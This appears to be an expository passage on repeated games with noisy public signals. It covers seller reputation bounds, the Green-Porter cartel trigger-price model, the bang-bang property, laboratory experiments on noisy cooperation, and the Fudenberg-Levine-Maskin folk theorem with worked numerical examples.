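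This mixed profile requires the seller to be exactly indifferent between high and low quality, while the pure profile only requires that she not prefer low quality. Suppose a bad signal ends the premium phase with probability 0.4 instead of 0.370. High quality is then worth 1.735 to her and low quality 1.729, so the profile with high quality for certain is still a PPE, but the one with the coin toss isn't. At 0.35 she strictly prefers low quality, and neither profile is a PPE.

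Randomising can also replace the permanent punishment. In Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2002), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, the seller tosses a fair coin in every period, whatever has happened, and the buyers respond only to the last signal. Let $\beta_g$ and $\beta_b$ be the probabilities that a buyer chooses premium after a good and a bad signal. A premium purchase is worth 2 more to the seller than a basic one, so she is indifferent when

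$$2\delta(p-q)(\beta_g - \beta_b) = 1.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$ this is impossible. Even if buyers always bought premium after a good signal and never after a bad one, the left-hand side would be only $0.8\,\delta$. The punishment has to last longer because one period of lost sales is too weak.

If low quality produced a good signal only 30 per cent of the time, the profile would work. At $\delta = 0.9$ the equation gives a difference of 0.926, so buyers can always buy premium after a good signal and do so with probability 0.074 after a bad one. If the first buyer buys premium, the seller gets 1.833, her maximum with these signals. The profile needs no public draw, and no punishment lasts more than one period. But it is delicate, because buyers choose the basic product after a bad signal only out of indifference, and must do so with exactly the right probability. They learn nothing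 from the signal about the next product, which is again high quality with probability 1/2.

### The bound for players who randomise

The coin-tossing seller is an instance of a general limit that Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin prove. For each action profile in which the short-lived players best-reply, take the long-lived player's worst current payoff among the actions she plays with positive probability. The highest of these numbers is her bound:

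$$v_i^* = \max_{\alpha}\ \min_{a_i \text{ played in } \alpha}\ u_i(a_i,\alpha_{-i}).$$

No Nash equilibrium at any discount factor gives the seller more than $v_i^*$. Suppose $V$ is her best equilibrium payoff, and consider the first period of an equilibrium that yields it. Every action she might play in that period gives her $V$ overall, including the one with the lowest current payoff. That action yields at most $v_i^*$ today and at most $V$ afterwards. So $V \le (1-\delta)v_i^* + \delta V$, which implies $V \le v_i^*$.

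The bound for the seller is 2. Buyers choose premium only if she uses high quality with positive probability, and high quality earns her at most 2 today. If she never uses high quality, buyers don't choose premium and she gets 1.

In other games, the long-lived player has to randomise to earn anything. The 1990 paper gives this example, in which player 1 is long-lived and each player 2 plays once:

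| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | −1, −100 |
| **D** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |

Player 2 chooses M if player 1 is certain to play U and R if she is certain to play D, and she gets 0 either way. He chooses L, the action she wants, only if she plays D with a probability between 1/2 and 100/101. If she plays U and D with equal probability and he chooses L, her average payoff is 3, but D yields only 2, so the bound on her payoff is 2.

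When players observe actions, she can reach a payoff of 2. At $\delta = 0.9$, she tosses the coin and player 2 chooses L. If she plays D, they continue as before. If she plays U, they use a public draw to switch with probability 1/9 to D and R for ever, which is a one-shot equilibrium worth 0 to her. U is then worth $0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times \tfrac89 \times 2 = 2$, the same as D. Playing U must carry this punishment even though it is not a deviation, because otherwise she would always play U and player 2 would no longer choose L.

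The lower end of the payoff set changes too. A short-lived player won't lower his own payoff to punish someone, so the minmax payoff must count only actions that could be his best reply. In another of the paper's examples, player 2 could hold player 1 to −2, but only with an action that always gives him less than his alternatives. The relevant minimum is therefore 0. To hold her to 0, player 2 must choose an action that is a best reply only if player 1 plays D at least half the time. Playing D lowers her payoff by 1 during the punishment, so she needs a reward for it. At $\delta = 0.9$, a 5.6 per cent chance of moving to a one-shot equilibrium worth 2 to her is just enough.

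With a single long-lived player and observed actions, every payoff from this minimum up to $v_i^*$ is possible if she is patient enough. The proof uses public draws, but the paper shows that the players can do without them, except perhaps at the minimum itself. They track the long-lived player's running total of payoffs and compare it with a target. If she gets too far ahead, they play a one-shot equilibrium that gives her less than the target until the total is back in line.

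Fudenberg and Levine (1994), in *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players*, found that a long-lived player's best equilibrium payoff is generally lower still when others see only a noisy signal of her realised actions. Their earlier working paper, *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information* (1989), shows that the reduction is strict if each long-lived player's action affects a separate signal, every signal is possible after every action, and the player cannot reach the bound with a one-shot best reply. The last condition matters because a player who already wants to take the prescribed action needs no punishments, so noise does not lower her payoff.

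In the example with U and D, suppose the public report of player 1's action is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. A report of U must still lead to punishment, so player 1 is now sometimes punished after playing D. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the most a very patient player 1 can get is $2 - 2\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.889 if one report in twenty is wrong and 1.980 if one in a hundred is. The working paper shows more generally that the maximum approaches the 1990 bound as the noise disappears.

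For a patient seller in the product-choice game, the best payoff depends on what buyers can see:

| What buyers see about past periods | Seller's highest payoff |
|---|---|
| The probabilities with which she randomised | 2.5 |
| The quality she chose | 2 |
| A signal that is good with probability 0.9 or 0.5 | 1.75 |
| A signal that is good with probability 2/3 or 1/3 | 1 |

These limits assume that the buyers are certain of the seller's payoffs. If they think she might be a committed type, who always produces high quality, a sufficiently patient seller gets nearly 2 or more in every Nash equilibrium, however small they consider the chance. Mailath and Samuelson explain that if she imitates this type, she can surprise the buyers in only a limited number of periods before they come to expect high quality, and those periods have little effect on a patient seller's average payoff. This holds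 even with the signals in the last row of the table. Cripps and colleagues show that such a reputation is temporary, because the buyers eventually learn that she is an ordinary seller. The reputation can also fail to help her if the buyers are slightly wrong about the committed type. Vong supposes that they slightly overestimate how often that type produces a good signal, say at 0.91 instead of 0.9. No mixture of high and low quality produces good signals that often, so the seller can't pass for the committed type in the long run, and even a very patient one gets no more than 1.75.

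## A cartel that sees only a noisy price

Research on repeated games with noisy public signals began with cartels. Firms in a cartel agree to restrict output to keep the price high, but each would earn more by secretly selling a little extra. A low price might mean that someone cheated, or just that demand was weak. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) showed how a cartel can police itself when its members see only the price.

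### Two phases and a trigger price

Each period, the firms privately choose outputs. The market price is $\theta\,p(Q)$, where $Q$ is total output and $\theta$ is a demand shock with mean 1. A new shock is drawn each period, and nobody observes it.

In the normal phase, each firm produces a restricted output $y$. If the price falls below a trigger price, all firms switch to the one-shot equilibrium (called the Cournot equilibrium when firms compete in outputs) for $T$ periods, whatever happens to the price in the meantime. Then they return to the normal phase. (Green and Porter count periods slightly differently, so that their price wars last $T-1$ periods.)

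Let $\pi(r)$ be a firm's expected profit if it produces $r$ while the others produce $y$, and $F(r)$ the probability that the price then falls below the trigger. Let $\pi_C$ be its Cournot profit. The value $V$ of the normal phase and the value $W$ at the start of a price war satisfy

$$V = (1-\delta)\pi(y) + \delta\,[(1-F(y))V + F(y)W],$$
$$W = (1-\delta^T)\pi_C + \delta^T V.$$

Solving them gives

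$$V = \pi_C + \frac{\pi(y)-\pi_C}{1 + X F(y)}, \qquad X = \delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^T.$$

$X$ is the discounted length of a war. The cartel's gain over Cournot profits shrinks as wars become longer or more frequent.

As with the partnership's fixed-length punishment, no firm gains by deviating during a war. In the normal phase, the one-shot deviation principle requires, for every alternative output $r$,

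$$\pi(r) - \pi(y) \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(V-W)\,[F(r)-F(y)].$$

The left side is the one-period gain. The right side is the value lost in a price war, converted into units of current profit, times the increase in the probability of a war.

For example, take two firms with no production costs and $p(Q) = 12 - Q$. Joint profits are highest when each produces 3, which gives each an expected profit of 18. In the Cournot equilibrium each produces 4 and earns 16. Suppose the logarithm of the demand shock is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the price is usually within 2 per cent of its average, and let $\delta = 0.9$.

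With two-period wars, a trigger price of 5.81 supports outputs of 3. The price averages 6 but falls below the trigger by chance in 5.8 per cent of periods. Each firm's value is 17.820 in the normal phase and 17.474 at the start of a war, so a war costs each firm $9 \times 0.346$, or about 3.11 in units of current profit.

### Small and large deviations

If producing $y$ is optimal, a tiny change in output can't help. The marginal profit from extra output must equal its marginal cost in added risk:

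$$\pi'(y) = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,(V-W)\,F'(y).$$

If the left side were larger than the right, a firm would produce slightly more, and if it were smaller, slightly less. Green and Porter derive this first-order condition from the requirement that no other output be better. The condition is necessary, but it only covers outputs close to $y$.

In the example, a trigger price of 5.87 satisfies the first-order condition with one-period wars, and a trigger of 5.81 satisfies it with two-period wars. Larger deviations give different answers in the two cases:

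| Output of the deviating firm | Gain in current profit | Expected loss, one-period wars | Expected loss, two-period wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| 3.3 | 0.81 | 1.26 | 2.43 |
| 3.5 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 2.92 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.93 |
| 4.5 | 2.25 | 1.37 | 2.93 |

One-period wars deter a firm from overproducing slightly, but not from producing 4.5, its one-shot best reply. Once output is high enough to make a war practically certain, producing more adds no further risk, while current profit keeps rising until output reaches 4.5. Two-period wars are costly enough to deter both deviations.

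The first-order condition can hold even at an output that is worse for the firm than any other nearby. With one-period wars, it also holds at a trigger price of 6.07, which is above the average price, and 73 per cent of normal periods then end in a war. At that trigger price, a firm does better by producing either 2.88 or 3.12 than by producing 3.

To check the equilibrium, one therefore has to compare the gain from deviating with the expected loss at every output, below $y$ as well as above it. The one-shot best reply is especially important to check, because the immediate gain is largest there. If several outputs satisfy the first-order condition, one has to compare their values.

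### Price wars when nobody cheats

In this equilibrium, every firm knows that no firm overproduces in the normal phase, so they can all infer that a low price results only from weak demand. Even so, in the example with two-period price wars, the firms start a war after about 17 normal periods on average.

Both firms would gain by overlooking the low price, since continuing to collude is worth 17.820 and fighting is worth 17.474. But if they expected to overlook low prices, each firm could raise its current profit from 18 to 20.25 by producing 4.5 instead of 3, without reducing its future profit, and both would want to cheat. They restricted output because they expected a low price to start a war, so they have to carry out the war when the price is low. PPE rules out profitable deviations by one firm at a time, but it allows punishments that all the firms together would prefer to cancel.

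In Green and Porter's model, recurrent price wars can be part of a working cartel. Earlier observers had usually taken a sudden collapse in prices to mean instead that a cartel had broken down or was fighting off a new competitor. Some concluded that regulators could leave such industries alone, since competition was already undermining the cartel.

They thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted the model well. In an illustration with parameters close to Porter's estimates for that industry, a price war begins about once a year and lasts ten weeks. Later evidence is less favourable. *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2009) summarises Ellison's 1994 reanalysis of the railroad data, which found that the railroads colluded more successfully than earlier estimates had suggested and identified several triggers of price wars. But the estimated punishments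 were too weak to deter cheating, and there were signs of secret price cuts, which should never happen in the model.

The model also assumes that firms choose only output and see only the common price, so they can't single out a suspected cheat. In Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), prices are private and each firm's sales are public. Signals that distinguish between firms can allow a cartel to give firms different incentives and avoid price wars. Collusion can also become harder when periods are short, so that firms can change output very often.

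### Rarer wars that last longer

A cartel can choose both its trigger price and the length of its wars. For outputs of 3 in the example, the lowest triggers that satisfy the first-order condition are:

| Length of war | Trigger price | Chance of a war per normal period | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period (not an equilibrium) | 5.87 | 14.3% | 17.772 |
| 2 periods | 5.81 | 5.8% | 17.820 |
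| 5 periods | 5.76 | 2.2% | 17.849 |
| 10 periods | 5.74 | 1.3% | 17.861 |
| For ever | 5.72 | 0.8% | 17.869 |

Permanent war is the harshest of these punishments, but it is best here because it lets the cartel react only to very low prices, which are better evidence of cheating. If one firm produces 3.1 instead of 3, the chance of a price below 5.81 rises fourfold, while the chance of a price below 5.72 rises more than sevenfold. A cartel that uses the lower threshold can therefore deter cheating equally well while punishing honest firms less often. The partnership had only one bad signal, so the partners could not choose to react only to stronger evidence.

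According to a 1992 survey by Pearce, quoted in *The Green-Porter model and APS(1986)* (2010), Porter found that permanent reversion is often optimal. Porter (1981), in *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, also showed that the best output for such a cartel generally exceeds the level that maximises joint profit. Near that level, a small increase in everyone's output barely lowers joint profit, but it reduces the temptation to cheat, so less frequent price wars are enough to deter cheating. With two-period wars, for instance, raising outputs from 3 to 3.1 reduces the chance of a war from 5.8 to 4.8 per cent and raises average profits from 17.820 to 17.829.

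In Porter's model, the cartel's optimal total output never falls when demand becomes noisier or the number of firms grows, and it approaches the Cournot level when there are very many firms. In the example with permanent price wars, the optimal output per firm rises from about 3.05 to about 3.14 when the noise rises from 2 to 5 per cent.

### Only the best and the worst

Porter compared only trigger strategies. In *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) looked for the best strongly symmetric equilibrium of any form. They found that an optimal equilibrium needs only two output levels and two sets of prices.

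The firms start at the first output level and stay there as long as the price falls in the first set. Otherwise they switch to the second output level and stay there as long as the price falls in the second set. After every price, the continuation payoff is therefore either the highest or the lowest that any strongly symmetric equilibrium can give. Economists call this the bang-bang property.

The lowest payoff can be below the Cournot profit, because firms may punish by producing more than the Cournot output. Each firm would then prefer to cut back, so the punishment phase must also give firms a reason to keep output high. Cutting output tends to raise the price, and the second set of prices must be chosen so that a firm that cuts back makes a return to collusion less likely.

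A harsher threat lets the cartel react only to even rarer prices. Suppose the two firms in the example could threaten to switch to an equilibrium worth only 10 to each of them. With outputs of 3, they would need to switch in only 0.16 per cent of periods instead of 0.8 per cent. Their average profit would rise only from 17.869 to 17.889, since the threat of permanent Cournot play already brings it close to 18.

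Extreme continuation payoffs are sufficient in two cases.

- **Public randomisation.** A public draw between the highest and lowest payoffs can replace any promise in between, as in the partnership's tolerant trigger.
- **Continuous signals.** Here the signal can do the job of the draw. Suppose the firms are supposed to receive an intermediate payoff whenever the price lies in a narrow band. They could instead look at the fourth decimal place of the price, and receive the highest payoff after some digits and the lowest after the others. Firms have almost no influence over that digit. If there are finitely many actions, a theorem of Lyapunov's says that one can divide up the prices so that every expected payoff is exactly the same as before, whichever actions the firms take.

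These arguments show only that one can replace intermediate promises without loss. Explaining why an optimal cartel often punishes after the lowest prices, rather than after some scattered set of prices, requires the further assumption that lower prices are always stronger evidence of cheating. Aoyagi and Fréchette prove that, under this assumption, a grim trigger with a single threshold gives the highest symmetric PPE payoff in a prisoner's dilemma with a continuous signal, if any cooperation is possible.

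With finitely many signals and no public draw, extreme payoffs may not be enough. In the partnership at $\delta = 0.9$, for example, if the partners could promise only the highest symmetric payoff or the lowest, 0, they could do no better than grim trigger, which yields 1.053. Shirking for two periods after a bad signal yields 1.708, because the payoff after that signal is 1.383 instead of 0.

In their 1990 paper, Abreu and colleagues extended the bang-bang property to asymmetric games. Continuation payoffs are then vectors, and the extremes are the corners of the set of equilibrium payoffs. This set can have many more than two corners, and Karabegovic notes that their number can grow rapidly from one round of the set iteration to the next.

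### Noisy cooperation in the laboratory

Economists seldom know which signals firms in real markets watch or how much those firms gain by cheating. Aoyagi and Fréchette avoided both problems by running the game in a laboratory with 240 students.

Students were paired, and in each period each student chose either low output, the cooperative action, or high output. Each earned 25 points if both chose low and 16 if both chose high. If they chose differently, the one with high output earned 28 and the other 15. The game ended after each period with probability 0.1, which corresponds to $\delta = 0.9$. Students then changed partners for the next game.

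Both students saw a public signal that averaged 20 if both had chosen low output, 18 if one had, and 16 if neither had. The experimenters added noise with a standard deviation of about $1.4\beta$ and varied $\beta$ between sessions. The students learned their earnings only at the end of each game, so they couldn't use them during the game to infer what the other player had done.

Two control treatments removed the basis for cooperation. In one, the students never saw a signal, and in the other, they changed partners after every period. The table rescales payoffs so that 0 stands for mutual high output and 1 for mutual low output. It leaves out the early games, when the students were still learning.

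| Treatment | Highest symmetric PPE payoff | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
| No noise ($\beta = 0$) | 1 | 0.845 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.948 | 0.774 |
| $\beta = 4$ | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| $\beta = 10$ | 0 | 0.467 |
| New partner every period | 0 | 0.418 |
| No signal | 0 | 0.270 |

The theoretical maximum drops to zero because the evidence of cheating becomes too weak. With these payoffs, punishment must be more than 4/3 times as likely after one player cheats as when both cooperate. Cheating can multiply the chance of a low signal by at most $e^{2/\beta}$, which is 7.4 at $\beta = 1$, 1.65 at $\beta = 4$ and 1.22 at $\beta = 10$. Since 1.22 is less than 4/3, no amount of patience makes cooperation possible in a strongly symmetric equilibrium at $\beta = 10$, the highest noise level.

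Payoffs fell as noise rose, as the theory predicts, and each difference was statistically significant. Also as predicted, the students cooperated more with experience in the three treatments where an equilibrium supports cooperation and less in the other three. In the first period of the last game, 85 per cent chose low output where an equilibrium supports cooperation, compared with 41 per cent in the other treatments.

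Payoff levels fit the theory less well. They were too low when the signal was accurate and too high when it was noisy. Asymmetric equilibria can't explain the excess in general, because the control treatments have only one equilibrium, in which both players always choose high output. Some students evidently cooperated without any incentive from future play. Aoyagi and Fréchette had chosen payoffs that encourage cooperation, and they suggest that mistakes explain part of the gap, since a mistake sets off punishments when players mostly cooperate but adds cooperation when they mostly don't. Aoyagi and Fréchette had no firm explanation of why students who saw no signal cooperated less than those who changed partners every period.

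They also estimated which strategies the students used, considering only strategies that switch between cooperation and punishment when the signal crosses a threshold. In every treatment with a signal except $\beta = 4$, the general version fitted no better than the simplest one, in which a student chooses low output if the latest signal was above a threshold and high output otherwise. This is the partnership profile that follows the last signal. Grim trigger would have given the students the highest equilibrium payoff. At $\beta = 10$ the evidence for any strategy is weak, because choosing at random with fixed probabilities fitted about as well.

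Two students who both follow the latest signal can be in equilibrium only if $\beta$ is at most about 3.4. That may partly explain why the simple strategy didn't fit at $\beta = 4$. At that value, the students seemed to demand a higher signal after they themselves had cheated, which a public strategy doesn't allow.

A more recent experiment complicates the finding that players cooperate more when equilibrium allows more cooperation. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) had subjects play a prisoner's dilemma in which each player's action produced a public signal that was wrong 20 per cent of the time. In one treatment, the two signals were independent. In the other, they were identical whenever the players chose the same action and independent otherwise. In that treatment, two different signals meant that exactly one player had cheated, so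 players could punish when the signals differed without ever punishing each other after both had cooperated.

The experimenters chose the payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.8 so that full cooperation was an equilibrium with correlated signals, while no cooperative PPE existed with independent ones. More than half of the students with correlated signals used strategies based on mismatches, mostly grim triggers. Yet they cooperated no more than the students with independent signals. One reason is that under a grim trigger, any mismatch ended cooperation for good. The other is that students with independent signals often did not punish bad ones, although in equilibrium this leniency would have made cheating profitable. All the students could chat before each game, which helps people to start out cooperating and may have made both groups more trusting than Aoyagi and Fréchette's subjects.

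## When two patient partners can approach efficiency

If both partners always worked, each would get 2, but the best symmetric equilibrium gives them 1.75 each. No PPE, even one that treats the partners differently, gives them more than 3.5 in total, however patient they are.

*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes a failure of this kind. In the game, two partners choose any amount of effort. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of their efforts (up to 1), and success is worth 1 to each partner. An effort of $a$ costs $ca^2$. If $c = 2.8$, partners who play once get 0.268 each, while efficient efforts would give them 0.357 each. No equilibrium of the repeated game gives them more than 0.3 on average, at any discount factor.

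In the equilibrium that reaches 0.3, each partner contributes an effort of 0.5, well above the efficient 0.357, until the first failure, and then they play the one-shot equilibrium forever. They overwork to make the signal reliable. At these efforts success is certain, so a failure proves that somebody slacked, and partners who both exert this effort are never punished. If they did not discount the future, they could reach efficient payoffs, so the set of equilibrium payoffs changes discontinuously when discounting disappears.

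### Where the missing 0.5 goes

Let $V$ be the highest total that any PPE of the running partnership gives the two partners, and suppose that both work in the first period. To be willing to work, each partner must lose at least $(1-\delta)/(0.4\,\delta)$ in continuation payoff after a bad signal. There is only one signal, so both must lose this amount at the same time. The total after a good signal is at most $V$, and a bad signal has probability 0.1. Therefore

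$$V \le 4(1-\delta) + \delta\left[V - 0.1 \times \frac{2(1-\delta)}{0.4\,\delta}\right] = 3.5(1-\delta) + \delta V,$$

which means $V \le 3.5$.

Other first-period actions do no better. If at least one partner is certain to shirk, today's total is at most 2, so $V$ is at most 2. If both work with positive probability, working less often lowers today's total and makes bad signals more common. It also makes the other partner's effort harder to detect, so punishments must be larger.

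The partners can't avoid the loss by moving value from partner 1 to partner 2 after a bad signal. That would encourage partner 1 to work, but partner 2 would then profit from bad signals and have even more reason to shirk. Wolitzky explains that the bad signal is equally bad news about both partners, so it gives no basis for a transfer from one to the other.

The problem would disappear if partner 2's effort were visible. The partners could then give him whatever partner 1 loses, and deter him from shirking with a separate threat that they never have to carry out. Radner and colleagues use this difference to explain why a patient employer and employee can come close to efficiency when only the employee's effort is hidden, while two partners with hidden efforts generally cannot.

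### One signal for each partner

In a variant with the same payoff table, two independent signals replace the shared one. Each partner's signal is good with probability 0.9 if that partner works and 0.5 if not, whatever the other does.

After a bad signal about one partner, that partner loses future payoffs worth 2.5 in units of the current period's payoff, which, as before, is just enough to deter shirking. But now the other partner receives this amount, so the transfer leaves their total payoff unchanged. When both partners work, each receives a transfer as often as they make one.

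Wolitzky first shows this by letting the partners pay each other at the end of each period. If anyone refuses to pay, both shirk forever. Refusing saves 2.5 today but loses 2 in every later period, so paying is optimal if $2.5(1-\delta) \le 2\delta$, or $\delta \ge 5/9$. Each partner then gets exactly 2.

Without money, a partner can compensate the other only by working while the other shirks. This is wasteful because, compared with a period in which both work, the one who works loses 3 and the other gains only 1. But patient partners need only small adjustments to their continuation payoffs in each period, and many of these cancel out before anyone has to work alone. Their payoffs can't reach 2 each, but can come arbitrarily close if they are patient enough.

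### The highest score in each direction

Fudenberg and Levine turned this reasoning into a method for any game. They assign each player a weight, $\lambda = (\lambda_1, \lambda_2)$, and look for the equilibrium with the highest weighted total $\lambda_1v_1 + \lambda_2v_2$. Its continuation payoffs are also equilibrium payoffs, so future play can transfer value between the players or destroy it, but can't raise the weighted total above this maximum.

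To express this as a linear program, measure changes in continuation payoffs in units of the current period's payoff:

$$w_i(y) = v_i + \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\,x_i(y).$$

For a given action profile $\alpha$, choose $v$ and $x$ to maximise $\lambda \cdot v$ subject to three constraints:

1. $v_i = u_i(\alpha) + \sum_y \pi(y\mid\alpha)\,x_i(y)$ for each player.
2. $v_i \ge u_i(a_i',\alpha_{-i}) + \sum_y \pi(y\mid a_i',\alpha_{-i})\,x_i(y)$ for each player and each alternative action.
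3. $\lambda \cdot x(y) \le 0$ after every signal.

The discount factor has dropped out, which leaves a one-period problem whose solution is the profile's score in direction $\lambda$. Every equilibrium payoff vector $v$ satisfies $\lambda \cdot v \le k^*(\lambda)$, where $k^*(\lambda)$ is the supremum of the scores over all profiles. With both weights equal to 1, this upper bound is 3.5 for the shared signal and 4 for separate signals.

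Each limit defines a half-space, the region on one side of a line, or of a plane if there are three players. At every discount factor, all PPE payoffs lie in the intersection of these half-spaces. Otherwise some PPE would have a weighted total above $k^*(\lambda)$ in some direction. The PPE with the highest weighted total in that direction would satisfy all three constraints, so $k^*(\lambda)$ could not be the highest score. Fudenberg and Levine also prove that if the intersection has as many dimensions as there are long-lived players, the set of PPE payoffs approaches the whole intersection as $\delta$ approaches 1.

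For the partnership with a shared signal, we can work out the intersection by hand. When both weights are positive, two profiles matter, apart from the mirror image of the second:

- If both partners work, each loses 0.25 on average, so the score is $1.75(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$.
- If only partner 1 works, the score is $-\lambda_1 + 3\lambda_2$, with no loss. Partner 2 already wants to shirk, so he can receive whatever partner 1 loses after a bad signal.

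The upper boundary therefore runs from $(1.75, 1.75)$ towards $(-1, 3)$ on one side and towards $(3, -1)$ on the other.

A negative weight on partner 1 shows how much partner 2 can get when partner 1 gets little. With weights of $-b$ and 1, both shirking scores 0. Partner 1 working alone scores $4.25 - 0.667b$ if $b$ is above 0.75. The two scores are equal at $b = 6.375$, so partner 2 can get at most 6.375 times as much as partner 1. This limit exists because partner 1, already near her minimum, will work only for a reward after a good signal, and partner 2 would start working if he gained much from good signals too.

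| What the partners see | Corners of the limit set |
|---|---|
| One shared signal | (0, 0), (0.37, 2.38), (1.75, 1.75), (2.38, 0.37) |
| One signal for each partner | (0, 0), (0, 2.67), (2, 2), (2.67, 0) |

The second row contains every feasible payoff pair that gives each partner at least the minmax payoff of 0.

Without full dimension, the intersection of the half-spaces can be too large. In an example by Fudenberg and Maskin, three players each choose 0 or 1 and observe one another's choices. Each gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. The intersection contains every payoff from 0 to 1, with all three players getting the same payoff. But whatever the players do, at least one can secure 1/4 by choosing the better action, and nobody can punish that player without suffering equally. In their 2007 paper on patient players, Fudenberg and colleagues restrict continuation payoffs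 to the line on which all three are equal and solve the linear programs again, which gives the correct range, from 1/4 to 1.

### Why patience makes transfers cheap

To prove the converse, Fudenberg and Levine take a smooth convex set inside the intersection and show that it is self-generating when players are patient enough. Payoffs on the boundary are the hardest to support, because their continuation payoffs must stay inside the set but vary enough to give players incentives.

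This example uses separate signals and a disc of payoff pairs with radius 0.5, centred at $(1.576, 1.576)$. The disc's highest total payoff is at $(1.929, 1.929)$. To support this pair, both partners work today and each earns 2, slightly more than 1.929. The average continuation payoffs can therefore lie inside the disc, at a distance of $0.1(1-\delta)/\delta$ from the boundary. The transfers then move the continuation payoffs sideways by $3.54(1-\delta)/\delta$, because one partner gains $2.5(1-\delta)/\delta$ and the other loses the same amount.

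By Pythagoras's theorem, a point at depth $d$ inside a disc of radius $R$ has room to move sideways by $\sqrt{2Rd - d^2}$. The depth is roughly proportional to $1-\delta$, so the room is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{1-\delta}$. As the partners become more patient, the room shrinks much more slowly than the transfers do:

| δ | Movement needed | Room available |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.393 | 0.105 |
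| 0.99 | 0.0357 | 0.0318 |
| 0.999 | 0.0035 | 0.0100 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0004 | 0.0032 |

For this point, the transfers fit when the discount factor is about 0.992 or higher. Other points on the boundary have different thresholds, but by compactness a single discount factor below 1 is high enough for all of them. The argument fails at the corner $(2, 2)$ of the feasible set, where there is no room to move sideways.

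### Telling deviations apart

Separate signals work because the partners can use them to tell, on average, who has shirked. Two rank conditions make this precise. The rank of a matrix is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a weighted sum of the other remaining rows.

When the players other than $i$ follow a profile $\alpha$, each of $i$'s actions gives a probability distribution over signals. These distributions form the rows of a matrix, and $\alpha$ has individual full rank for $i$ if the matrix's rank equals the number of $i$'s actions. Some continuation payoffs then make $i$ indifferent among all her actions, so the others can motivate her to take any of them.

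The profile has pairwise full rank for players $i$ and $j$ if their two matrices, stacked together, have rank equal to the number of $i$'s actions plus the number of $j$'s actions, minus 1. The rank can't be higher because both matrices contain information about what happens when nobody deviates. Pairwise full rank lets the players give both $i$ and $j$ the right incentives while keeping a weighted total of their payoffs constant.

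If both partners are supposed to work, the shared signal gives these rows:

| | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 works | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Partner 1 shirks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Partner 2 works | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Partner 2 shirks | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each partner's two rows have rank 2, so individual full rank holds. Pairwise full rank fails at every profile because it requires all four rows together to have rank 3, and with only two signals their rank cannot exceed 2.

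With separate signals, there are four possible outcomes. The first letter stands for the signal about partner 1 (G for good, B for bad):

| | GG | GB | BG | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Only partner 1 shirks | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Only partner 2 shirks | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The row for both working appears twice in the stacked matrix, once for each partner. The three different rows have rank 3, so pairwise full rank holds.

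### The folk theorem

The 1994 folk theorem of Fudenberg and colleagues has several versions, all of which assume that the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax has full dimension. One Nash-threat version requires at least one action profile, possibly mixed, to have pairwise full rank for every pair of players. Sufficiently patient players can then reach any payoff vector in the interior of the feasible set that gives everyone more than some one-shot equilibrium does. The minmax version allows any payoffs above the minmax, but also requires individual full rank at every pure action profile.

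The extra condition concerns the incentives of the players who carry out a punishment, since holding someone to the minmax may require them to take actions they dislike. Under Nash threats, the worst punishment is a one-shot equilibrium, which requires no further incentives. In the partnership, the minmax payoff equals the one-shot equilibrium payoff, so the two versions allow the same payoffs.

Pairwise full rank at a single profile is enough, even if the players don't want to use that profile. Suppose the partners see only how many of their two individual signals were good. When both are supposed to work, shirking by partner 1 has exactly the same effect on this count as shirking by partner 2, so pairwise full rank fails there. The score with equal weights is again 3.5.

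Now let partner 2 shirk in one period in a hundred. This lowers the total only from 4 to 3.98, but partner 1's effort now affects the count slightly differently from his. Pairwise full rank holds, and the partners can transfer value without destroying any:

| Number of good signals | Change in partner 1's continuation payoff, relative to two good signals |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 1 | +127.5 |
| 0 | −995 |

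Partner 2's continuation payoff changes by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Each partner then loses exactly 1 on average by shirking. These changes span more than 1,100 periods' worth of payoffs, compared with 5 when each partner has a separate signal, so the partners need far more patience. They can bring the score as close to 4 as they like by making partner 2 shirk even less often, but it drops to 3.5 if he never shirks.

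*Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2005), a memo on the theorem, quotes the original paper's comment that the equilibria in the cartel models of Green and Porter and of Abreu and colleagues are necessarily inefficient only because they are symmetric. Even slight asymmetry restores the folk theorem. The failure found by Radner and colleagues comes instead from having too few signals for the number of actions. According to the memo, almost all games have a profile with pairwise full rank if there are at least as many signals as any two players have actions between them.

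Another Nash-threat version replaces full rank with pairwise identifiability at every pure profile. This condition requires the rank of the stacked matrix to equal the sum of the two players' individual ranks, minus 1. Some of a player's actions may then be indistinguishable from each other, as long as one player's detectable deviations don't look like another's. This version depends on Lemma 5.5 of the 1994 paper, which states that if a pure profile is enforceable and pairwise identifiable for all pairs, it can be enforced by transfers whose weighted total is constant, for any weights that are nonzero for at least two players.

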